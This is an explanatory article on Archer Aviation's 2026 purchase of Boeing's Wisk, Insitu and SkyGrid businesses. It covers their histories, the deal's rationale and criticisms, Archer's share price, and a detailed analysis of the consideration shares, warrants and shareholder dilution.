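# Archer's purchase of Wisk, Insitu and SkyGrid from Boeing

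## The four companies and the sale in outline

Archer Aviation, a Californian company developing an electric air taxi, bought three businesses from the aircraft maker Boeing in 2026. Wisk is developing an air taxi that carries no pilot, Insitu makes military drones, and SkyGrid makes software for managing air traffic. Archer paid with its own shares and with warrants (rights to buy new shares at a fixed price within a set period), which left Boeing as its largest shareholder.

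Archer and Boeing signed the purchase agreement on 9 August 2026, according to Archer Aviation's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the notice that a listed American company files after a major event. They announced it the next day. The sale closed on 1 December, a little ahead of their year-end target, according to *Archer Completes Acquisition of Boeing’s Wisk, Insitu, and SkyGrid* (2026), an article in the trade publication Aviation International News. Boeing Emirates, a small Abu Dhabi company attached to Insitu, will move to Archer once regulators in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) approve.

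Boeing has been selling businesses outside commercial jets since Kelly Ortberg became its chief executive, according to AIN's *Archer To Acquire Wisk, Insitu, and SkyGrid from Boeing*. In 2025 it sold a group of navigation and flight-planning software businesses for $10.5 billion. The joint announcement, Boeing's *Archer to Shape Physical AI Future of Aerospace and Defense* (2026), presented Archer's purchase as the creation of an "end-to-end physical AI platform".

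### The vocabulary

An eVTOL is an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically, so it needs no runway. It rises on propellers, much as a helicopter rises on its rotor. Most designs then fly forward on a wing, because a wing can hold the aircraft up with far less power than propellers can. The change from propeller lift to wing lift, called transition, is among the hardest things to get right. Developers intend most eVTOLs as air taxis for short paid trips in and around cities.

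An uncrewed aircraft system (UAS) is a drone and everything a ground crew needs to use it: a control station, data links, and launch and recovery equipment. Insitu's ScanEagle drone takes off from a catapult and returns by snagging a hanging rope, so a ship without a flight deck can carry it.

Type certification is the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval of an aircraft design. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree which safety rules apply, and then how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each of them (the "means of compliance"). Tests and analyses follow, and the FAA decides which of them count as evidence. Normal commercial passenger service requires a type-certified aircraft. News reports do not always distinguish type certification from lesser permissions. An airworthiness certificate covers an individual aircraft, and the FAA issues experimental ones for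 test flying. An executive order in June 2025 also set up a federal pilot programme that lets selected projects operate eVTOLs before type certification.

The industry uses "physical AI" to mean AI that perceives, predicts or acts in the physical world, but there is no agreed technical test for it. In this sale, the term covers at least three different jobs.

One job is flying the aircraft, which means holding it steady, following a route, keeping clear of obstacles and landing. This is autonomy in the usual sense, an aircraft's ability to fly a mission without a pilot's continuous control. It can use learned models or fixed rules that engineers wrote by hand, and much of the autonomy in aviation uses fixed rules. Wisk works mainly on this job.

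Traffic prediction software on the ground takes in the positions of many aircraft and estimates where they will be some minutes later, so that a controller or another program can keep them apart. SkyGrid's product is software of this kind. ZEE, an AI model that Archer announced in July 2026, largely is too. Archer trained it on flight tracks, radio calls, maps and weather.

The remaining job is analysing sensor data. A surveillance drone can film the sea for most of a day, and software that picks out the one boat of interest saves an analyst from watching all the footage. Insitu sells what Boeing calls "AI-enabled software solutions" alongside its drones.

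Skill at one of these jobs is weak evidence of skill at another, because they use different data and their errors have different consequences. Missing a boat leaves a gap in an intelligence report, while missing an aircraft can cause a collision. An air taxi's flight software must also satisfy the FAA before the aircraft can carry paying passengers in normal service, a requirement that doesn't apply to software that sorts drone video.

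### Archer Aviation

Archer was founded in 2018 and is based in San Jose. Co-founder Adam Goldstein runs it. Its main product is Midnight, an eVTOL that carries a pilot and four passengers, cruises at up to 150 miles per hour and has a range of up to 100 miles, according to American Machinist's *Boeing Completes eVTOL, Drone Sale to Archer* (2026).

American Machinist also describes Midnight as "nearing certification", which looks generous. In August Goldstein said the aircraft was in the fourth and final phase of type certification, with its means of compliance fully accepted. That is real progress, but much of the formal testing happens in the final phase. Pilots had by then flown Midnight with both vertical and runway take-offs, including a trip between the Californian airports of Salinas and Monterey. By November they had still not completed a transition from hover to flight on the wing.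 Goldstein then promised it by the end of the year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Archer Aviation CEO sets year-end target for piloted transition flight* (2026). AIN reported in August that Archer was aiming for certification in 2026 or 2027, and 2026 is now almost over. Midnight was still uncertified when the sale closed, according to Browning's *Archer completes acquisition of Boeing’s Wisk, Insitu and SkyGrid* (2026).

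Archer has very little revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $5.1 million and a net loss of $274.6 million, according to EconoTimes' *Archer Reports $274.6 Million Third-Quarter Loss on $5.1 Million Revenue* (2026). With the two earlier quarters, revenue for the first nine months comes to about $12 million. The growth came from sources other than air taxi fares. AIN traced the second quarter's increase to Archer's operations at Hawthorne Airport in Los Angeles. The third quarter's better-than-expected revenue came from the first deliveries of electric engines and battery packs to Anduril, an American defence technology company, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Archer Aviation Q3 2026* (2026).

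Anduril is also Archer's partner in a hybrid-electric uncrewed aircraft with two versions, Thunder for military missions and Halo for commercial ones. The partners showed Thunder at the Farnborough air show in July 2026, but neither version had flown when Archer agreed to buy the Boeing businesses. Archer had already bought some of this technology from two eVTOL developers, acquiring intellectual property and composites capability from Overair in August 2025 and a patent portfolio from Lilium that October.

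### Insitu

Insitu, based in Bingen, Washington, is the oldest of the three businesses in the sale and the only one for which the companies published a revenue figure. It began with weather research. In 1996 the US Navy gave it a small-business research contract for an uncrewed aircraft to monitor the environment, and with industry and university partners it built the first such aircraft to cross the Atlantic, according to the US Department of Defense's *Insitu creates milestones in UAS technology*.

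Insitu's military business came through Boeing. The two companies became partners in 2002 and together developed ScanEagle, a small, long-endurance surveillance drone. The US Navy has used it since July 2005 and by January 2009 had flown it from ships 1,500 times, on vessels ranging from a destroyer to small combatant craft (Boeing, 2009). Boeing announced its purchase of Insitu on 22 July 2008, when ScanEagle had passed 100,000 operational flight hours (Boeing, 2008), and completed it on 9 September (Boeing, 2008). Insitu remained a separate subsidiary for the next 18 years.

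Insitu's current work includes larger aircraft. Defense Daily's *Archer Acquiring Boeing Businesses That Add Drones, Autonomy And Air Traffic Management* places the company in the US military's Group 3, a class of drones that weigh less than 1,320 pounds and fly below 18,000 feet. These drones are used to watch a coast or a battlefield from a distance, and are much smaller than the best-known armed drones.

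Archer and Boeing describe Insitu as profitable, with more than $200 million in annual revenue, over 3,500 UAS "manufactured and fielded", and operations across 35 countries. A footnote to the announcement bases the financial claim on "Insitu's current financials and financial estimates", so it is partly a projection. The 3,500 appears to be the total Insitu has ever delivered, which is a poor guide to how many drones are flying today. The 35 countries seem to be where Insitu has customers rather than offices, since the same announcement credits it with helping the armed forces of 35 nations and lists offices in four countries (the US, Australia, the UK and the UAE).

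### Wisk

Wisk, based in Mountain View, California, grew out of Zee.Aero, which started in 2010 with money from Google co-founder Larry Page. (Zee.Aero is not the same as ZEE, Archer's AI model.) Zee.Aero became part of Kitty Hawk, another company that Page backed, and in 2019 Kitty Hawk and Boeing put the air taxi programme into a joint venture, Wisk. Boeing invested a further $450 million in January 2022. Kitty Hawk began winding down later that year, and Boeing became Wisk's sole owner in May 2023.

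Over those 16 years the engineers have built six generations of eVTOL and made more than 1,700 test flights, by Boeing's count. The current design, Gen 6, seats four passengers and has no pilot on board. It first flew in December 2025 in Hollister, California, and Wisk has been testing two prototypes during 2026. Wisk has been aiming to enter service by 2030. Like Archer, it has no certified aircraft, so Archer bought a second development programme, which is some years behind its own and will be harder to get approved. Wisk sued Archer over trade secrets in 2021, and the companies settled in 2023.

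The announcements give a combined figure for flight hours that obscures the difference between Wisk and Insitu. In August the companies credited the three businesses with "nearly two million combined flight hours", and by December, in its account of the closing, Archer was calling these autonomous flight hours. Almost all of them must come from Insitu's surveillance drones, which have operators on the ground and nobody on board. Even if each of Wisk's 1,700 test flights had lasted an hour, a generous assumption for a battery-powered prototype, they would make up less than 0.1% of the total. The figure is good evidence that Insitu can keep drones flying in difficult places, but very little evidence about how a pilotless air taxi would perform with passengers.

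### SkyGrid

Boeing formed SkyGrid in 2018 as a joint venture with SparkCognition, an AI company in Austin, Texas. They planned to build an airspace management system using AI and blockchain, a type of shared ledger that was popular at the time. SkyGrid later added detailed local weather data from the forecasting company ClimaCell and released an app that drone operators could use to plan missions.

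SkyGrid's present aim is broader. Boeing describes a ground-based traffic management system that works with any make of aircraft and would let pilotless air taxis and drones share the sky with other aircraft. Air traffic control today relies largely on controllers talking to pilots by radio, so an aircraft with no pilot on board needs another way to receive instructions and warnings. The announcement calls SkyGrid's technology a "digital foundation" for future airspace but names no customer for it and gives no revenue.

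Boeing folded SkyGrid into Wisk in the middle of 2025. The purchase agreement, made a year later, has five parties besides Boeing and Archer: Wisk Aero, Insitu, an Australian affiliate of each, and Boeing Emirates. AIN pointed out that SkyGrid is not a party because it was sold as part of Wisk.

### From signing to closing

The sale needed several kinds of permission. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the US antitrust authorities and wait, so that the authorities can object before the sale goes through. That period ran out at 11:59 p.m. on 18 September, according to secwatch.observer's *Archer clears HSR waiting period for Boeing acquisition of Wisk, Insitu, SkyGrid* (2026), a machine-written summary of Archer's filing. The authorities let the time pass without blocking the sale, but this doesn't mean they ruled that it does no harm to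 competition. The agreement also called for approvals under national security and foreign investment laws, which is unsurprising for a maker of military drones, and the New York Stock Exchange had to agree to list Boeing's new shares. On 9 November Goldstein said that only one of nearly 20 approvals from governments and third parties was still missing.

Boeing Emirates is the only company in the sale that did not transfer to Archer at the closing. Boeing will keep it until the transfer, which Archer expects in the coming months. The purchase agreement calls it Insitu Emirates, and it is registered in Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone with its own company law. It matters to Archer more than its size suggests, because Insitu already sells and supports drones in the region and Archer has spent two years preparing to launch its air taxi service in the UAE. Insitu's revenue of more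 than $200 million is a figure from before the closing, so it may include some business that Archer does not yet own.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 August 2026 | Archer and Boeing sign the purchase agreement |
| 10 August 2026 | The companies announce the sale, and Archer files its terms |
| 18 September 2026 | The US antitrust waiting period expires |
| 9 November 2026 | Goldstein reports one approval outstanding out of nearly 20 |
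| 1 December 2026 | The sale closes, and Wisk (with SkyGrid) and Insitu pass to Archer |
| 2 December 2026 | Archer announces the closing |
| Pending | Boeing Emirates passes to Archer, if UAE regulators approve |

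## The cases for and against the purchase

Archer, Boeing and their critics agree on most of the facts of the sale but disagree about why Boeing sold, what Archer gained, and whether air taxis will ever earn back the money companies have invested in them.

### Archer's case

Goldstein made Archer's case on the day of the announcement, in the *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) and then on the second-quarter earnings call (2026). On the call, he said the passenger market could be enormous, but it is hard to say when or how fast it will grow. Defence can bring in money sooner, because armed forces approve aircraft for their own use and can often fly them away from civil traffic. He wants defence sales to support the air taxi until it has approval and customers, so that Archer has to sell fewer new shares.

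Insitu is the part of the purchase that brings in money straight away, with annual revenue many times Archer's own. Priya Gupta, Archer's interim chief financial officer, expected Insitu to cover its own costs after the closing, and perhaps some of Archer's other spending if it grows as Archer hopes. She also expected Archer's cash burn (its spending minus its income) to stay "relatively flat". By November Goldstein was relying more on Insitu. His goal for 2027 was to grow its revenue quickly enough to "meaningfully offset" the cost of bringing Midnight to market, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Archer Aviation CEO* (2026). The article interprets this to mean that Insitu would fund Archer through 2027, which is a stronger claim than he made.

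Goldstein thinks Archer can do better with Insitu than Boeing did, mostly because Archer is smaller. He pointed out that Boeing builds airliners and fighters, so even a fivefold rise in Insitu's sales would barely affect Boeing's results, while the same growth would change Archer. He said that Insitu's present revenue largely reflects sales from years ago, and that militaries now want more surveillance drones and new kinds of them. At first, Archer will concentrate on building more of the drones Insitu already sells. This is a plausible account of how a large company neglects a small subsidiary, but evidence of orders would strengthen it, and Goldstein gave no figures for them.

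Although Wisk is known as an air taxi company, Goldstein wrote that Archer was buying it to speed up Halo and Thunder, Archer's joint project with Anduril. Thunder would be a "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside a crewed attack helicopter such as the Apache. Gupta put the total market for the two versions above $100 billion over the coming decades. Archer is aiming for a first flight in 2027 and deliveries from 2029.

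Archer had already spent about a year assembling a team to work on the aircraft's autonomy, flight controls and sensors. Goldstein said Archer could get the same results with Wisk in "a fraction of the time". Wisk's technology would go on Halo first and on passenger aircraft later, "when the FAA is ready to certify autonomy".

That order makes sense if most of the work on autonomy carries over from one aircraft to another. Tom Muniz, an Archer executive, told analysts that his team had run Midnight's flight control code in a simulator of Halo, and that the simulated aircraft flew well even though no one had yet adapted the code to it. That result is encouraging, but holding an aircraft steady is only the lowest layer of autonomy, and it is easier in a simulator than in real flight.

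Goldstein also expects the two companies' engineers to work together easily, because Archer and Wisk chose the same basic layout of twelve propellers, six of which tilt. Wisk sued Archer over the similarity in 2021. According to AIN, Wisk accused Archer of copying the patented design of Gen 6 in an early demonstrator, and Archer replied that Wisk had applied for the patent only after learning of Archer's design at a recruitment meeting. When they settled in 2023, Archer named Wisk its exclusive provider of autonomous flight technology. If that arrangement still held in 2026, Archer had more reason than other buyers to care who owned Wisk, because it depended on Wisk for that technology.

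The AI part of the case depends on combining ZEE with the software and data Archer acquired. Archer calls ZEE a foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. Goldstein wants to pair it with SkyGrid's software in a "must have" product for countries modernising their air traffic control. He thinks this market will at first be too small to interest a company of Boeing's size. Gupta hoped that Archer's AI products would bring in revenue and profit as early as 2027.

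Goldstein said that the flight hours of Insitu's drones had produced one of the largest datasets of its kind, and that the data would feed directly into Archer's work on autonomy. According to AIN, the companies also said that autonomy and airspace software from all three businesses would feed ZEE.

Archer used no cash for the purchase, so it could keep its cash and short-term investments, roughly $1.6 billion at the end of June, for its own programmes. Goldstein treats the form of payment as an endorsement by Boeing, which accepted shares, agreed not to sell them for a year, and took warrants that will be worth using only if Archer's share price rises a long way. He acknowledged to analysts that it was "still early days" in working out the strategy and that the engineering teams would need an exploratory period to find out what they could share.

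### Boeing's case

Boeing has made only two major sales since it finished a review of its businesses in 2024, Catchpole reported for Reuters on 14 August in *Boeing's Wisk sale unlikely to kick off another divestment round*. In 2025, it sold software businesses to the private equity firm Thoma Bravo for $10.5 billion, including Jeppesen, known for its navigation charts, and ForeFlight, a flight-planning app. The other was the sale to Archer.

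The money from Boeing's sale to Thoma Bravo helped to stabilise its balance sheet. Archer's shares were worth about a tenth as much when the companies announced the purchase, and they do nothing for Boeing's finances in the near term because it has to hold them for a year. Boeing also gave up Insitu's profits, but it got immediate relief from Wisk. Richard Aboulafia, managing director of the consultancy AeroDynamic Advisory, told Reuters that Wisk was taking up Boeing's money and managers' time with no clear payoff coming.

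Boeing's account is more positive. It comes mainly from Brian Yutko, who ran Wisk from February 2023 to May 2025 and now heads product development at Boeing Commercial Airplanes. In an email to Reuters, he called the sale a "win-win" and wrote that Boeing could concentrate on its commercial, defence and services businesses while continuing to apply the technology to its own products. Its stake in Archer would also let it share in any success. In the announcement, he added that the sale would help the three businesses develop their products and reach the market faster, according to the trade publication Commercial UAV News.

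Yutko is not a neutral source. Goldstein says Archer's relationship with Boeing, and with Yutko in particular, was the main reason for the purchase. Yutko has since joined Archer's board as Boeing's representative, AIN reported.

Some people in the industry believe that Boeing never had much interest in a self-flying taxi business and valued Wisk purely as a technology incubator for autonomous systems on its future airliners, according to AIN. Yutko rejected this at the Farnborough air show in July, a few weeks before the sale. He said that any company working to advance a technology has to make an earnest effort to reach the market, because otherwise it is unlikely to produce breakthroughs with practical uses.

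Yutko's defence is odd because he justified the air taxi by the technology that comes from building one, which is close to what the incubator theory claims. The terms of the sale also fit that theory, since Boeing gave up the air taxi and kept access to the autonomy technology. But Boeing would have asked for the same terms if it had sincerely wanted the air taxi and then lost patience. If the theory is right, Archer cannot treat Boeing's years of investment in Wisk as evidence that Boeing thought an air taxi could make money.

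Boeing had also offered Wisk to other major eVTOL developers, who turned it down, according to unnamed people whom Catchpole described as familiar with the discussions. It is unclear what price Boeing asked or whether Insitu was part of the offer. Even so, the reported refusals cast some doubt on Goldstein's account of Boeing choosing Archer as the right long-term partner.

Critics read Boeing's willingness to take shares as a sign that it wanted to be rid of the risk. Goldstein replied on X that payment in shares showed how well Boeing understood the long-term value of the combination. A seller with several eager buyers can usually get cash, and Insitu, which makes a profit, could probably have found a cash buyer on its own. Boeing may have included Insitu because it thinks highly of Archer's prospects, or because Wisk was hard to sell without it. The refusals make the second explanation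 somewhat more likely, which weakens Goldstein's argument.

### The sceptics' case

Aboulafia (2026) was scathing about the purchase in *July/August 2026 Letter*. He congratulated Boeing on getting rid of the business and said he had never understood why Boeing bought it. He predicted that Boeing would eventually write off its Archer shares and that the loss would be too small for anyone to notice. He is an aerospace consultant, and the letter discloses no shareholding in Archer, Boeing or their rivals. He does not object to electric aircraft in general, but thinks those designed to use runways promise far better economics than those that take off vertically.

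He sees the purchase as part of a wider turn to military work. BETA Technologies, an American maker of electric aircraft, unveiled a military cargo drone at Farnborough. Joby Aviation, one of Archer's main rivals, bought Resonant Sciences, a defence technology company, for $500 million. Venture capital for defence technology reached $14.6 billion in the first five months of 2026, about nine times its 2020 level. The stock market enthusiasm that once financed eVTOL companies, by contrast, faded long ago.

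Aboulafia thinks Archer and Joby want revenue because investors have become wary of companies that have none. He suggests they may also expect the government to rescue them if they own businesses the military needs. He gives no evidence for this guess about their motives.

His argument from the companies' behaviour is harder to dismiss. He writes that the people who promised a trillion-dollar market in air taxis are now spending scarce cash on something completely different. That fits Joby, whose purchase came to 18% of its total assets, better than it fits Archer, which paid in shares. But Archer funds itself largely by selling shares, so they are scarce too.

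Goldstein's partial answer, given to analysts, is that defence could bridge the gap to profit and that commercial flying will remain the larger market. Neither man seems to expect air taxis alone to cover Archer's costs in the next few years, but they disagree about whether air taxis ever will.

Aboulafia also asks what the new military eVTOLs can do that existing piston or turbine helicopters and drones cannot. The question matters for Wisk because Archer says it bought the company for the sake of Halo and Thunder. On the August call, Muniz said a hybrid power system would let the new aircraft carry heavier loads further and faster than Midnight, but a military buyer would be more likely to compare it with a helicopter.

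Established manufacturers have been leaving the air taxi business. Textron, which owns Cessna and the helicopter maker Bell, quietly wound down its Nexus eVTOL when it closed its electric aviation unit, and Airbus Helicopters paused work on its CityAirbus NextGen, according to AIN. Eve, backed by the Brazilian manufacturer Embraer, is an exception. Several specialist developers have also dropped out, including Lilium, Volocopter, Supernal and Overair, according to Aboulafia.

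How much this should worry Archer depends on why the manufacturers left. A company that builds airliners or helicopters may have better uses for its engineers, and may drop an air taxi that a specialist could still make profitable. Goldstein's argument about size would explain that, but not why other eVTOL developers turned Wisk down, because air taxis are their main business. They may have had their own autonomy programmes, or too little money to take on another company's. But they were well placed to judge Wisk's value, so their refusal is stronger evidence against the purchase than the departure of Textron or Airbus.

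For Archer's existing shareholders, the most direct complaint is dilution, the fall in their percentage of the company when it issues new shares. The shares issued to Boeing have already caused some, and more may follow. Moadel (2026), in *Archer Aviation Tumbles 8%, Breaks Below $3*, an article for 24/7 Wall St., asked whether the air taxi business can survive without another share sale. Archer and Boeing have evidently considered one, since Boeing has promised to buy more stock if Archer raises at least $400 million by the end of March 2027.

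Wisk adds to the pressure on Archer's cash. Archer has taken over a programme that Boeing no longer wanted to pay for, and at worst it will have to fund both Gen 6 and Midnight through type certification. It may not have to fund both, however. Goldstein said Archer would complete many of the products that Boeing's businesses had begun, but he did not specifically promise to finish Gen 6, and his plan directs Wisk's engineers towards Halo. Archer could save a great deal by dropping Gen 6, but investors would then have to judge the price of Wisk mainly on its engineers, software and patents.

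Aboulafia's letter does not discuss Archer's AI claims, but a sceptic could easily challenge them. Calling three such different businesses a platform implies that each improves the others, which would justify paying more for them together than separately. If they don't, Archer owns a drone maker and two development projects, and "physical AI" is a label that helps sell shares.

Analysts at investment banks were much more favorable. On the August call, several of them congratulated Archer, and Andres Sheppard of Cantor Fitzgerald said the company was clearly no longer just an eVTOL company. Edison Yu of Deutsche Bank said Archer had made some of its purchases of the past few years at a very good price. This praise deserves less weight because investment banks earn fees when companies sell shares, and analysts depend on access to the managers they write about.

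Amit Dayal of H.C. Wainwright asked how Archer would contain its spending with so much more to run. Goldstein said he couldn't say much while the sale was pending, but pointed to the shared aircraft layout, Insitu's cash flow, and the hope that defence programmes would pay for some of the research. James Kirby of JPMorgan asked how much access Boeing would have to the technology. Goldstein replied that Archer would own the intellectual property and share it back with Boeing for flight controls, autonomy and "several other areas". According to AIN, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies described the arrangement as a cross-licence in a note on 10 August.

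### The share price

Investors liked the purchase at first. By Thursday 13 August, Archer's shares were almost 24% above their price on the Friday before the announcement, according to Catchpole. Most of the rise seems to have come on Monday 10 August, when the shares closed at $6.26. Archer published its quarterly results after trading ended that day, so the purchase is the most likely cause. The rise is more notable because a company's shares often fall when it pays for a purchase with new shares.

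The gain did not last. On 20 November the shares fell 8% to below $3. They had recovered to $3.51 by 1 December, the day the sale closed, but were still 44% below their closing price on 10 August.

Events outside Archer partly explain the fall on 20 November, which Moadel described as part of a rout in air taxi companies. EHang, a Chinese maker, lost 6% that day and Joby lost 3%, and the wider market was falling too.

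Other reasons concern Archer's finances. On 9 November, Archer reported a third-quarter loss of 35 cents a share, compared with the 24 cents analysts had expected. 24/7 Wall St. attributed most of the difference to share-based pay, an expense for warrants connected with the carmaker Stellantis, the costs of the acquisition, and litigation. Later that month, *Archer Aviation Is Still Down 18% in a Month* (Moadel, 2026) described the purchase from Boeing, a defence customer and heavy cash burn as pulling investors in opposite directions.

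These reports give little reason to blame the purchase for the fall. According to Moadel, two of Archer's rivals that had not bought Boeing's businesses had lost even more of their value over the year by 20 November. Falling confidence in air taxis and doubts about how long Archer's money will last explain more of the fall. The fall does count against one part of Boeing's case, because the stake that Yutko presented as a way to share in Archer's success has so far mostly exposed Boeing to Archer's losses.

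### The points in dispute

Supporters and critics of the purchase disagree on five questions. On price, the question is whether the shares and warrants Archer gave Boeing were worth more than the businesses it got. On cash, it is whether Insitu can earn enough to substantially reduce Archer's losses. On AI, it is whether ZEE and the three businesses can improve one another in practice. On approval, it is when, if ever, the FAA will allow an air taxi with no pilot on board to carry paying passengers. On control, it is how much of Wisk's technology Archer has to itself, now that Boeing is a licensee, Archer's largest shareholder and a member of its board.

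## What Archer paid

Archer paid Boeing in new shares and two warrants, so the purchase price depends on Archer's share price, which fell by almost half between the announcement and the closing. Archer set out the terms in its Form 8-K of 10 August and the final numbers in another 8-K on 2 December. secwatch.observer's *Archer closes Boeing Wisk/Insitu/SkyGrid deal* (2026), another machine-written summary, gives these numbers, and AIN's report of the closing agrees with them.

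### The consideration shares

The companies agreed on a percentage of Archer without fixing its dollar value. According to Archer's August filing, Archer had to issue new Class A shares (the class that trades on the stock exchange) equal to 19.75% of the Class A shares outstanding just before the closing. On 1 December this came to 155,306,835 new shares. Dividing by 0.1975 gives about 786 million Class A shares outstanding beforehand.

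That count assumes that neither of two adjustments in the agreement applied. The first required Boeing to leave an agreed amount of cash in the three businesses, after subtracting their debts and the costs of the sale. If they held more, Boeing would receive the excess, and if they held less, Archer would issue fewer shares. The second allowed Archer to leave some shares out of the count if it had issued them to raise money before the closing. Either adjustment could only have reduced the number of shares Boeing got, so the old count may have been somewhat higher than 786 million.

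AIN calculated that 155.3 million shares would have been worth about $972 million at Archer's closing price of $6.26 on 10 August. At the closing price of $3.51 on 1 December, they were worth about $545 million. The August figure is only a rough guide to the value the companies thought they were agreeing to, because it applies December's number of shares to a price that had already jumped on news of the purchase. The negotiators had been working with a lower price the week before.

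Boeing bore the fall in the value of the payment because the agreement set the payment by a percentage formula, not as a fixed sum of money. If Archer had owed $972 million in shares, it would have had to issue about 277 million of them at $3.51, and Boeing would have ended up with 26% of the company. Under the formula, the fall did not further dilute Archer's other shareholders.

### Boeing's percentage of Archer

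Browning, writing for the news site Zag Daily, reported in December that Boeing had taken a stake of "nearly 20%". In August, AIN (2026) described it as just under one-fifth. Both descriptions appear to come from the 19.75% in the agreement, but that figure is Boeing's new shares as a percentage of the old share count. For every 100 old shares there are now 119.75, of which Boeing received 19.75, so its stake is 16.5%. The magazine Airways gives the same figure and explanation.

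Boeing could still own 19.75% of the enlarged company if it already had about 31 million Archer shares. It invested in Archer in 2023, as part of a $215 million share sale described by Fenwick, the law firm that represented Archer. Stellantis put in $70 million, and Boeing, United Airlines, ARK Invest and others supplied the remaining $145 million. Even if Boeing had supplied all $145 million, it would have had to pay less than about $4.75 a share to get 31 million shares, and its actual part was presumably much smaller. The best estimate of its stake is therefore 16.5%, plus whatever it still holds from 2023, including any shares from Wisk's settlement with Archer.

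The purchase diluted Archer's other shareholders. An investor who owned 1% of Archer before the closing owned about 0.84% after it, but Archer now included Insitu, Wisk and SkyGrid.

### The warrants

Each of Boeing's two warrants covers 32,266,391 new shares. One has an exercise price of $13.00 and lasts until December 2029. The other has an exercise price of $17.88 and lasts until December 2030. Boeing cannot use either before 1 December 2027.

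The August filing sets the number of shares Boeing can buy with each warrant at $100 million divided by Archer's average share price, weighted by trading volume, over the five trading days before the closing. The $100 million only fixes the number of shares. It is neither the value of a warrant nor the amount Boeing would pay to exercise it, though Boardroom Alpha, a data service that republished the filing, summarised the payment as including "two $100M warrants".

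Dividing $100 million by the final number of shares, 32,266,391, gives an average price of about $3.10. The five days ended on 30 November, shortly after the fall below $3 that Moadel reported, so the companies sized the warrants when Archer's share price was near a low. At $6.26, each warrant would have covered about 16 million shares, so the fall in price roughly doubled the number. The exercise prices stayed the same, which left them much further above the share price. Archer's shares would have to rise from $3.51 to 3.7 times that price before the $13.00 warrant was worth exercising, and to 5.1 times before the $17.88 warrant was. At $13.00 a share, Archer would be worth about $12 billion, compared with $3.3 billion at the closing.

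The table gives the value of Boeing's shares at several prices, and the profit it would make by exercising both warrants.

| Archer's share price | Value of the consideration shares | Profit from exercising the warrants |
|---|---|---|
| $3.10 (average used to size the warrants) | $481 million | None |
| $3.51 (close on 1 December) | $545 million | None |
| $6.26 (close on 10 August) | $972 million | None |
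| $13.00 | $2.02 billion | None |
| $17.88 | $2.78 billion | $157 million |
| $20.00 | $3.11 billion | $294 million |

Even at $20.00, the warrants would add less than a tenth to the value of the shares, so they are a minor part of the payment unless Archer does extraordinarily well.

The warrants still have some value today, because Archer's shares may rise before they expire. The standard way to estimate this value is the Black-Scholes formula, which uses the share price, the exercise price, the time left, the interest rate and how widely the share price swings (its volatility). With a share price of $3.51, an interest rate of 4% and an assumed annual volatility of 60% to 100%, which is reasonable for a share as unsteady as Archer's, the two warrants together are worth roughly $25 million to $90 million. On the same assumptions, August's share price would have produced warrants that covered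 fewer shares but were worth more, so the larger number of shares did not make up for the fall in price.

Boeing can exercise each warrant by paying cash or by giving up some of the shares to cover the exercise price. Exercising both warrants in full for cash would bring Archer about $996 million. At a market price of $20.00 a share, giving up shares instead would leave Boeing with about 14.7 million shares rather than 64.5 million. This would dilute other shareholders much less, but Archer would raise no money.

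Boeing may not use the warrants to reach 19.9% or more of Archer's Class A shares or votes. Exercising both warrants in full for cash would take it to nearly 22%. But Boeing alone can waive the limit, so it gives Archer's other shareholders little protection. The limit is more useful to Boeing, which might have accounting or regulatory reasons to stay below 20%.

### The shareholder vote

Archer's shareholders did not have to approve the purchase. The New York Stock Exchange generally requires a listed company to hold a vote before it issues new shares equal to 20% or more of those already outstanding. Archer had 786 million shares outstanding before the purchase, so the threshold was about 157.3 million, and it issued 2 million fewer. The rule and the agreement both measure new shares against the earlier count, so the companies probably chose 19.75% to stay below the threshold.

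The August filing supports this reading. Under it, the companies would bring forward the signing of Boeing's promise to buy more stock if the exchange confirmed that the purchase itself needed no vote and that the extra stock would not be added to the consideration shares. The companies evidently had the rule in mind. Avoiding a vote made the sale quicker and more certain, but it also gave Archer's existing shareholders, whose holdings shrank, no say in whether 16.5% of the company was a fair price.

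Shareholders will vote on the warrants. Together with the consideration shares, the warrant shares equal about 28% of the old share count, well above the threshold. Archer has to call a special meeting within 60 days of the closing, by 30 January 2027, and make commercially reasonable efforts to win approval. (It would have up to 90 days if an annual meeting were due in that time, but its last one was in June.) Archer has sought this kind of approval before. Its *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), sent to shareholders before that year's annual meeting, asked them to approve issuing shares to Stellantis.

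If shareholders have not approved the warrants by 1 December 2027, new warrants will replace them on the same terms, except that Archer will settle them in cash. At $20.00 a share, Archer would owe Boeing about $294 million if Boeing exercised both. If shareholders approve the warrants later, any unexercised part will convert back into ordinary warrants.

A shareholder who dislikes dilution therefore has little to gain by voting against the warrants. Boeing would make the same profit either way, but after a "no" Archer would have to find the money. Archer would owe nothing until its shares passed $13.00, though, and a company worth more than $12 billion should be able to raise such a sum. A "no" would have a more immediate effect, because Boeing's promise to buy more stock also depends on the vote.

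### The $55 million forward purchase

Boeing has agreed to buy up to $55 million of additional Archer shares if Archer asks it to. Archer can ask only once, by 31 March 2027, and only alongside a sale to other investors that it expects to raise at least $400 million. Boeing will pay the lowest price that any investor pays in that sale.

The investment Boeing promised is modest, at about a fifth of Archer's net loss in the third quarter of 2026. It may mainly help by encouraging other investors, since Archer could tell them that its largest shareholder was buying too. Boeing takes little risk on the price because it gets the best terms available. But it has to put in cash, so the promise is better evidence of its confidence in Archer than its acceptance of Archer's shares as payment.

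The table estimates how much existing shareholders could be diluted if Archer made the smallest qualifying sale at $3.51 a share and Boeing later exercised both warrants in full for cash. It excludes any shares that Boeing owned before the purchase and shares that Archer issues for other reasons, such as staff pay. It also assumes that existing shareholders buy none of the new stock.

| Stage | Total shares | Shareholders from before the purchase | Boeing |
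|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the closing | 786 million | 100% | 0% |
| After the consideration shares | 942 million | 83.5% | 16.5% |
| After a $400 million sale and Boeing's $55 million | 1,071 million | 73.4% | 16.0% |
| After Boeing exercises both warrants | 1,136 million | 69.2% | 20.7% |

The sale of new shares would dilute earlier shareholders more than the warrants would, and it could happen much sooner. New shares in a large offering usually sell below the market price, so the actual dilution would probably be somewhat greater. Boeing's $55 million would keep its percentage almost level. The last row applies only if the share price rises above $17.88, in which case Archer's shareholders would own a smaller part of a far more valuable company.

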